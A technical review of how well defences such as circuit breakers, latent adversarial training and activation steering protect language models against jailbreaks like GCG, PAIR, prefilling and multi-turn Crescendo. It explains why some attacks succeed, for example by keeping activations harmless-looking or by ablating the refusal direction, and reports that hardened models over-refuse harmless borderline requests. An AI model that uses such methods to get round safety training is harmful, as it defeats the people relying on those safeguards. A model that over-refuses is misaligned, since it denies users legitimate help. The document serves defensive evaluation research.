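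| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.9% | 39.7% | 92.0% |
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 32.3% | 79.0% | over 99.9% |

A published success rate is the share of requests on which one attempt worked, not the chance of success per try. HarmBench's rules remove randomness from the answers, so sending the same prompt again produces the same answer. With a rate of 2.5 per cent on 240 requests, the attack could work every time on six requests and never on the other 234, so 20 identical tries would still break only six.

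Even with randomness in the answers, requests differ in difficulty. Let pᵢ be the chance per try on request i, and N the number of requests. The expected success rate after n tries is

P = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

If one in 20 requests works half the time and the rest never work, the single-try rate is still 2.5 per cent, but the rate after 20 tries is only 5 per cent. The simple formula gives the highest possible rate for a given average chance per try, because any variation between requests lowers the rate.

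In Li and colleagues' results, six automated attacks together broke 20 of the 240 requests on RR and 24 on LAT. If the attacks had succeeded independently of one another, we would expect about 29 on each model. Assuming that both counts use the same verdicts, different attacks tended to succeed on the same requests, especially on RR.

Adaptive attacks push the result the other way. PAIR and the reinforcement-learning attack that Nasr and colleagues used on RR both learn from failed tries, so later tries can be more likely to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests that differ in difficulty.

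They also tested repetition alone by sending each of 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times, with no jailbreak. They used the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally. When they sent each request once, none of their three graders recorded a success. After 100 tries, the StrongREJECT-style grader had counted at least one harmful answer to half the requests. If all the requests were equally likely to succeed, that would imply a chance of about 0.7 per cent per try. The grader that matches refusal phrases counted a success for every request, though the answers included incoherent and unrelated text.

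More attempts also give the grader more chances to make an error. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and an attack draws 512 answers per request, as in Limbach and colleagues' tests of RR and LAT, the chance of at least one false success on a request is 1 − 0.999⁵¹², or about 40 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because real errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of answer. Even so, false positives could noticeably raise the measured success rates, so it matters that Limbach and colleagues corrected RR's rate for them but not LAT's.

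Rankings can also depend on how many tries each attack gets. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack beat DeepInception by 32 points under their original settings. When they limited both attacks to at most five candidate answers, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack's parallel searches from five to one, DeepInception won by 50 points.

### Differences too small to interpret

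Testers use a limited list of requests, so a success rate comes with a margin of error. For a measured rate p̂ on N requests, the Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for rates near zero, is

[ p̂ + z²/2N ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N² ) ] / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Six successes in 240 requests give p̂ = 2.5 per cent. The centre of the interval is 3.2 per cent and its half-width is 2.1, so it runs from about 1.2 to 5.3 per cent.

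Almost every outside measurement of standard GCG against RR on Llama 3 falls inside this range, including 2, 2.9 and 3.4 per cent, and so does Li and colleagues' 2.9 per cent for LAT. These figures are not evidence that one model resists GCG better than another. If one model fails on six of 240 requests, a second would have to fail on about 15, or 6.3 per cent, for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level in an ordinary test.

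Smaller lists of requests make the results more uncertain. In *MixAT*'s tests, PAIR succeeded against LAT on 8 of 40 requests, or 20 per cent, with an interval of about 10 to 35 per cent.

The interval covers only the choice of requests, not randomness in the attack, which can be large. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeated attacks with five random seeds, most configurations varied by up to 20 points and one by 50. However, each test used only ten prompts, so one changed result was worth ten points. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds less visible sources of variation, such as the tokenizer, the template that formats a conversation, and the model's numerical precision. These settings often differ between papers, and researchers do not always report them.

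### Refusals on WildChat and OR-Bench

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore a drawback to weigh against a low success rate. RR's developers report that it raised Llama 3's refusal rate on 500 harmless WildChat requests from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent, or from 11 refusals to 31. This increase is too large to attribute to chance.

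Thompson and Sklar found a much bigger increase in refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that use words and themes associated with harm. Llama 3 refused 4 per cent of them, and its RR version refused 38.5 per cent.

Most WildChat users ask for ordinary help that gives a model little reason to refuse, so even an oversensitive model can score well there, whereas OR-Bench consists of borderline cases. The UltraChat conversations in RR's retain set are also probably closer to WildChat than to OR-Bench, and the set's XSTest prompts were evidently not enough to prevent over-refusal on OR-Bench.

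A reader of Thompson and Sklar's results pointed out that RR refused much less than Anthropic's Claude Opus on WildChat, but not on OR-Bench. Thompson and Sklar then tested more models on both sets. Their WildChat figures were close to the developers', but RR was a clear outlier on OR-Bench. They preferred OR-Bench because it concentrates on requests where over-refusal is likely. They suspected that RR had shifted towards reacting to particular words. For example, it refused to tell someone with Covid how to get treatment without breaking the law.

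A commenter replied that this could not be the whole explanation, because RR also refused harmful requests in French and harmful requests without obvious trigger words, such as a euphemistic question about killing one's boss. Another reader doubted that refusing suspicious-sounding requests was much of a flaw, since few people who ask how to install ordinary software specify that they want to do it without committing a crime. Thompson and Sklar accepted that where a developer draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests is separate from how hard the line is to get around, but they argued that moving the line is the easiest way to make a model look more robust.

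Which benchmark matters more depends on the users. A general assistant will mostly receive requests like those in WildChat. Nurses, security staff and crime novelists will send many more like those in OR-Bench, and could find the RR model frustrating.

### How much of RR's gain could over-refusal explain?

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses any that score above a cut-off. Suppose also that the scores of harmless requests and of attacks each follow a bell curve with the same spread. Training that only lowers the cut-off makes the model refuse more of both, but doesn't make it better at telling them apart.

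On OR-Bench, a refusal rate of 4 per cent puts the original cut-off 1.75 standard deviations above the average harmless score, and a rate of 38.5 per cent puts the new one 0.29 above it, a drop of 1.46. GCG succeeded on 44.5 per cent of requests to the original Llama 3, which puts the original cut-off 0.14 standard deviations below the average GCG score. Lowering it by 1.46 would put it 1.60 below that average, and only 5.5 per cent of GCG requests would still succeed. The same calculation with the WildChat refusal rates moves the cut-off by 0.48 standard deviations.

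| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original | Predicted from WildChat refusals | Predicted from OR-Bench refusals | Measured with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 8.6 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 71.1 | 33.5 | 3.3 |

A lower cut-off for refusing could explain most of the improvement against GCG if OR-Bench correctly shows how far the cut-off moved, but less than half if WildChat does. Against PAIR, the small shift on WildChat is enough by itself to predict a rate close to the measured one. Neither shift comes close to explaining the fall to 3.3 per cent against prefilling, so RR must do something there beyond refusing suspicious requests more readily.

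This model is only a rough guide. PAIR rewrites its prompts in response to refusals, so its scores would not stay on a fixed curve. Prefilling acts after the point where a model would normally refuse, and RR can break off an answer without refusing. A fairer comparison would adjust the unhardened model's tendency to refuse until it matched RR's on harmless requests, then compare attack success rates on the two models. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they set the thresholds of their harmfulness probes to match RR's refusals, but not when they compared RR with the original model.

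### Refusals by the LAT models

Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones and measured the share each model answered. On Llama 3, the original model and the version with refusal training alone answered all of them, and RT-EAT-LAT answered 99.8 per cent. On Llama 2, the original model answered 97.6 per cent, RT-EAT-LAT 96.2 per cent and the version with refusal training alone 93.6 per cent.

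The Llama 3 figures are not comparable with RR's, though they look better, because they come from different tests. The original Llama 3 refused 4 per cent of OR-Bench prompts and none of the GPT-4 requests, which suggests that the GPT-4 set was easier. Sheshadri and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an evasive or useless answer counted as compliance. The released LAT model refused more harmless requests than *MixAT*'s weaker retrained copy, so some of its robustness may come from a lower threshold for refusing, as with RR. The 99.8 per cent figure does not show this.

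## Why do the gains carry over to some attacks and not others?

RR reduced prefilling's success by far more than a lower threshold for refusing could explain, but PAIR kept up to 40 per cent of its success against the same models. LAT also protects better against GCG than against PAIR. Zou and colleagues, who developed RR, had not expected this difference because they argued that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that produced it. Later experiments suggest that their argument holds only when the text before the harmful answer resembles the training examples.

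### The shared-state hypothesis

A chat model processes its own answer token by token, so it has activations for the words of a harmful answer as well as for the request. Write rep(r | p) for its activations on a harmful answer r that follows a prompt p. The developers' claim is, in effect, that for any two prompts p and p′ that lead to the same answer,

rep(r | p) ≈ rep(r | p′)

If this is true, training a model not to produce a harmful output r after a blunt request also trains it not to produce r after any jailbreak. Developers would need examples of every kind of harmful output, but no examples of attacks.

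Zou and colleagues add that a harmful answer takes many steps to write, and the attacker has to keep control at each one. If rerouting had a 5 per cent chance of starting at each token of a 100-token answer, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, of such answers would be completed. But this advantage shrinks if a prompt changes the activations throughout the answer, because that lowers the chance of rerouting at every token. If the chance fell to 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent of the answers would be completed.

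The developers also limited their conclusion to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and the model replies.

### Activations on a prefilled answer

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis is that the activations of the original and RR versions of Llama 3 diverge early on a prefilled harmful answer, starting at layer 10. They barely differ at layer 5.

Training applied the rerouting loss at two layers, including layer 10, so a change that starts at layer 10 is not evidence of where the model represents harm. The norms of the activations also often grew much larger, which is more informative because the rerouting loss does not reward this side effect. Mistral reacted to the same prefilled answer in the same way.

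When Zou and colleagues disguised one key word of that answer, Mistral's activations changed only after the model began generating its own text. They say that under attack the model commonly starts a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it gives any useful information. The example shows that a small change in wording can delay the rerouting.

The published examples are a few prefilled answers about making drugs or bombs. They show that RR works as its developers intended on text close to its training data, but they don't show whether PAIR or a human-written jailbreak leads to the same activations.

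### Training on one category of harm

Llama 3 models trained on a single category of harm resisted attacks best in that category. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which predicts protection against new attacks but not against new kinds of harmful output. But the result also suggests that RR learns to reroute harmful text on particular subjects, and that the model has no single internal state that all harmful text shares.

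Zou and colleagues report that the category mattered much less on Mistral, but they don't explain why. Rerouting may affect a wider range of activations in Mistral, which had little prior refusal training. That would protect against more categories, but it could also interfere with harmless requests on similar subjects.

### Crescendo against the RR model

Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tried it on the original Llama 3 8B and on the released RR version, using ten objectives from different categories of harm. When asked directly, the RR model refused nine of them and produced the incoherent text typical of circuit breakers for the other.

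The Microsoft researchers used PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems, to run 20 automated attacks per objective on each model. One language model wrote the attacker's messages and could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. Another judged the replies against written criteria for each objective.

Crescendo attacks were scored as successful 54.2 per cent of the time on the RR model, against 64.2 per cent on the original. Crescendo therefore kept 84 per cent of its success rate, about twice the share that PAIR kept in the developers' tests. This is consistent with the results of human red teamers, who succeeded on half of their requests to the same model, mostly over several turns.

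Attack success rates for single objectives varied widely. The rate for a petrol bomb manual fell from 55.6 per cent on the original model to 7.1 per cent on the RR model, while the rate for firearm conversion instructions rose from 52.9 to 62.5 per cent. These rates can't come from 20 runs per objective, because each would then be a multiple of 5 per cent. They fit 13 to 18 runs per objective on the RR model, with 83 successes in about 153 runs overall, and about 111 successes in 173 runs on the original model. If all the missing runs had failed, the overall rates would be 41.5 per cent on the RR model and 55.5 per cent on the original.

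The ten-point difference between the two models is 1.8 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The data are consistent with RR giving no protection against Crescendo or with a modest benefit concentrated in a few objectives.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the language model that scored the attacks did not always follow their definition of a successful jailbreak, so the 54.2 per cent could be too high or too low. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because the same scorer judged both, unless the scorer makes more mistakes on the broken text that RR tends to produce.

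### The same answer after different conversations

To find out why Crescendo works, the researchers ran five successful attacks on the RR model by hand and checked each against their own criteria. They then kept the final harmful answer fixed and changed what the model had read before it. This is close to a direct test of the hypothesis. If it is correct, the activations on the answer should hardly change.

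To judge whether an activation looked harmful, the researchers trained a neural-network probe, as RR's developers had, to distinguish the circuit breaker set's activations from the retain set's. They took 2,400 request-and-answer pairs from each set and recorded the activations on every token of the answers. For the RR model they used layer 20, one of the layers its training had targeted. On single-turn examples it had not seen, the probe was right 99.9 per cent of the time for the RR model, and an equivalent probe was right 99.7 per cent of the time for the original model.

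The researchers then measured the share of the final answer's tokens that the probe classified as harmful. This share tended to fall as the model read more of the preceding conversation, usually dropping sharply between one turn and two. The exception was the firearm example, which may lie outside the kinds of harm in the circuit breaker set. After the full conversation, the tokens were closer to the retain set than to the circuit breaker set. Replacing the conversation with a blunt version of the request raised the share considerably in every example. The same pattern appeared in both models.

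So rep(r | p), the model's representation of an answer r given a prompt p, depends on p, at least for these five answers. The same words can produce activations like those of harmful text or like those of ordinary text, depending on what came before them. This matters for RR because its retain loss trains the model to keep its activations on ordinary text unchanged. If an answer's activations resemble those of the retain set, nothing in the training pushes the model to stop writing.

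Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo may work because no single message contains an explicit sign of harm, so the activations stay in a region that the model associates with harmless text. On this account, the conversation contains all the context that the harmful answer needs by the last turn, and the activations on that answer still look harmless.

Two further experiments tested which parts of the conversation cause the shift. In the first, the earlier turns were merged into a single user message. The probe's readings hardly changed, so the content of the conversation matters more than its division into turns. In the second, the model could not use its own earlier replies, and the share of harmful tokens rose in some examples and barely changed in others. The model's replies therefore contribute to the effect in some conversations, but in others it seems to come mostly from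 the user's messages.

It is less clear what the change in activations means than that it occurs. The probe learned to separate two data sets, and the researchers acknowledge that it may respond to some other difference between those sets and a Crescendo conversation, such as length or style. All five conversations were also successful attacks. If the activations in failed Crescendo attempts look just as harmless, the shift doesn't determine whether an attack works.

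### Whether other attacks work the same way

PAIR may benefit from the same effect, since its prompts often surround a request with innocent-looking context, but Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only Crescendo. Two other studies looked for a mechanism shared by many jailbreaks in ordinary chat models and reached opposite conclusions.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2026) found that a vector extracted from a model's activations on one class of jailbreak also weakened jailbreaks from classes with quite different wording. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism, and found evidence that effective ones noticeably reduce how harmful the prompt appears to the model.

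A shared mechanism of that kind would not help RR. If successful jailbreaks all reduce how strongly the model represents harm, they also all avoid the activations RR was trained to reroute. Crescendo fits this description.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found much less in common between attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and, for each of five open models, trained probes to predict from activations on the prompt's last token whether the attack would succeed. On attack types seen in training, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time for three models and at least 70 per cent for the other two.

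Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than guessing, which means a feature linked to success under the known attacks was linked to failure under the new one. The probes transferred consistently only on a Mistral model with little safety training. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

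That conclusion may be too strong. Success rates varied a great deal between attacks, so a probe could score well by identifying which attack was used. Such a probe would be useless on a new attack even if all jailbreaks worked for the same reason. The evidence for a common mechanism is also inconclusive, because a vector that makes a model more likely to refuse in general would weaken every jailbreak, whether or not they share a mechanism.

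Both studies focus on how models represent prompts. RR's training covers prompts too, but its developers' hypothesis is about the activations behind the answer. A model might represent the prompts of two attacks very differently and still reach the same internal state when it answers them. The Crescendo experiment is a better test of the hypothesis because it examined the answer.

### What LAT does to the refusal direction

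LAT trains the model to refuse even when its activations are disturbed, and doesn't depend on a shared harmful state. Whether its protection carries over therefore depends partly on how the model represents refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examined that representation in three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one trained against perturbed embeddings, and one trained with the earlier, untargeted form of LAT at layer 4. None of the three is RT-EAT-LAT.

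Earlier work had found that chat models encode refusal mostly along a single direction in their activations. To find it, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 14 on 100 harmful instructions and on 100 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, this gives the refusal direction r̂. An attacker with the model's weights can remove the direction from every activation x:

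x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 0), their dot product is 3, so x′ is (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). This vector is at right angles to r̂, so it has no component in the refusal direction.

LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more, which would have made this attack harder. They broke down the differences between harmful and harmless activations into independent components and measured how much of the variation each one explained. The first two components explained 49 and 5 per cent in the original model, and 54 and 20 per cent in the LAT model. Training on embeddings left the pattern much the same, at 44 and 5 per cent.

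They then removed the refusal direction and measured how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests. Higher is better for the defender.

| Model under attack | Direction from the original | Direction from the embedding-trained model | Direction from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20.4 | – | 10.8 |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 24.0 | 38.1 | 13.7 |
| Trained with LAT | 25.8 | – | 16.9 |

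The researchers tried two directions on all three models, and the LAT model refused most often with both, though its lead over the embedding-trained model is small and could be noise when the direction comes from the original model. The LAT model's direction did the most damage to every model. An attacker would normally compute the direction from the model under attack. In that case the LAT model refuses 16.9 per cent of requests, the original 20.4 per cent and the embedding-trained model 38.1 per cent. The gap between the first two is about 1.4 standard errors, while the embedding-trained model does clearly better.

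LAT seems to have given the model a cleaner refusal signal, which is easier to attack for anyone with access to the model's internals. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction worked almost as well on the released LAT model as on the original Llama 3. How this affects chat attacks is conjecture. A refusal signal helps only if the prompt triggers it. If the model doesn't recognize PAIR's prompts, or harmful questions framed as historical interest, as harmful, then strengthening its response to harmful-looking prompts would not help much. Nobody has tested this explanation on RT-EAT-LAT.

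### Training on more kinds of attack

Developers can try training on more kinds of attack. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps AlphaSteer, an earlier defence that learns from known jailbreaks how to push a model's activations towards refusal. They trained it on Mistral 7B Instruct v2 with progressively more kinds of attack. The table gives StrongREJECT scores as percentages, where lower is better.

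| Attacks used in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended model) | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 |
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 |
| All five, and a few-shot attack | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

Training on GCG alone cut the scores of the other four attacks by roughly 40 to 50 per cent, so some of the protection was general. Adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer made those two attacks almost completely ineffective but lowered PAIR's score by less than three points. PAIR became ineffective only when the training included PAIR and its close relative TAP. On this evidence, adding attacks to the training mainly protects against similar attacks. AlphaSteer applies one linear rule to all activations, so a more flexible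 defence might carry its gains over to more attacks.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that new jailbreaks largely recombine techniques, which they call skills, from older ones. They therefore propose covering these skills instead of whole attacks. They used language models to extract skills from 32 attack papers published over two years, and compressed the skills into a small dictionary. Combinations of a few earlier skills described unseen attacks well, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

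Part of that improvement would appear even if the hypothesis were false, since a larger dictionary has more ways to describe anything. Describing an attack after the fact also doesn't show that a defender could have predicted it. The training results are stronger evidence. Dabas and colleagues trained models on varied combinations of skills and report much better robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, with few refusals of harmless requests. They also found that covering more skills mattered more than adding data.

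This approach shows the model jailbreaks during training, which LAT and RR aim to avoid. It also makes "held out" harder to define, because a new attack may only be a new combination of components the model has already trained on.

### Training on simulated activations

Chen and colleagues designed their own defence to widen coverage without using jailbreak prompts. It leaves the model's weights alone and corrects its activations while it answers. A small neural network f gives each activation h a number, which training makes higher for activations that lead to refusal. The gradient of f points in the direction in which that number rises fastest, and the program moves the activation along it in 20 small steps:

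h ← h + η ∇f(h)

where η is the step size. Training aims for a gradient near zero on harmless activations, so that ordinary conversations pass through almost unchanged, and a large one on activations that lead to harmful answers.

The defence needs examples of such activations. The program adds a vector of a set length to the activations of a harmful request that the model refuses. It searches for vectors that cause large, consistent changes deeper in the network and are hard for f to correct. It then updates f to correct them and repeats the search. LAT similarly alternates between attack and defence.

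Of the 512 simulated activation vectors for each model, an average of 148 made Llama 3 give a harmful answer to a request it would otherwise refuse, and 267 did the same to Mistral.

The comparison with RR and LAT covered the five HarmBench attacks in the AlphaSteer table and HarmBench's few-shot attack. The first three numeric columns show StrongREJECT scores from a small fine-tuned grader, and the last shows the refusal rate on OR-Bench, all as percentages.

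| Model | GCG | PAIR | Average of six attacks | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.8 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| with RR | 3.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 49.0 |
| with LAT | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 38.4 |
| with simulated activations | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 | 62.9 | 59.7 | 1.7 |
| with RR | 7.7 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 83.3 |
| with LAT | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 32.3 |
| with simulated activations | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 20.7 |
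| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.9 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 4.6 |
| with RR | 5.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 35.5 |
| with LAT | 5.9 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 28.3 |
| with simulated activations | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 23.3 |

The new method is about as robust as RR, slightly less so on Llama 3 and slightly more so on the other two models. It also has much the same weakness against PAIR. On Llama 3, PAIR kept 38 per cent of its original score against the new method and 37 per cent against RR, while GCG kept 14 and 11 per cent. On Qwen, PAIR kept 18 per cent against the new method and 27 per cent against RR. PAIR's Llama 3 shares are uncertain because it scored only 16.0 per cent on the undefended model, so a grader that gives even a few points to harmless answers would inflate them.

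On Mistral, PAIR kept only about 10 per cent of its score against both methods, no more than GCG did, whereas RR's developers had found that PAIR kept 34 per cent against RR. One possible reason is that this version of RR refused 83.3 per cent of borderline harmless requests, and a model that refuses so readily will also refuse many of PAIR's prompts. The high refusal rate is also consistent with the idea that rerouting on Mistral affects a wide range of activations, although the developers' own Mistral model refused only 3.4 per cent of ordinary WildChat requests.

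The new method's clearest advantage is its lower refusal rate, but the test favours it. Chen and colleagues trained it on 500 borderline requests from OR-Bench, while RR's published recipe takes its borderline requests from XSTest. Unless the two baselines were trained on the same examples, part of the gap comes from the data rather than the method.

The researchers tried to show that the gains come from wider coverage. For each real attack, they took the ten main directions of variation in the activations it produces, and calculated how much of a simulated activation h lies along them:

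coverage(h) = ‖P h‖² / ‖h‖²

where P projects an activation onto those ten directions. If h were (3, 4) and the attack varied only along the first axis, the coverage would be 9/25, or 0.36. They averaged this over the 20 simulated activations that matched each attack best. As training went on, coverage increased for all six attacks and their scores fell.

That correlation is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Chen and colleagues present coverage as an aid to interpretation, not as causal proof. Their comparisons between training methods are more informative. When they removed the adversarial part of the search, coverage stayed low and the defence levelled off at a worse score. When the search instead looked for activations that force a fixed compliant opening, coverage improved mainly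 for a few attacks and soon stopped rising.

This last result supports the suspicion that training against an affirmative target mostly protects against attacks that use one. It need not conflict with Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that targeted LAT beat untargeted LAT on prefilling and GCG, because their targets were whole harmful answers and their untargeted perturbations could succeed by making the model produce nonsense. The vectors in the newer study, by contrast, had to change the model's behaviour consistently from prompt to prompt.

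Chen and colleagues also adapted GCG to their defence on Mistral. GCG's score rose from 7.1 to 12.6 per cent when it optimised against the defended model, and to 15.5 per cent when it also searched for strings that f would find hard to correct. Both scores are far below the undefended model's 63.3 per cent. But the adapted attack still aimed for a fixed harmful answer, whereas the objective that most increased GCG's success against RR was based on the model's own sampled answers.

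The researchers expect the simulation to miss attacks written in ciphers or other encodings, which may produce activations that adding a vector can't easily reach. The simulation also starts from requests that the model recognises as harmful and refuses. An attack that builds up gradually over a conversation, such as Crescendo, may never bring the model near that starting point, and the six test attacks included none of this kind.
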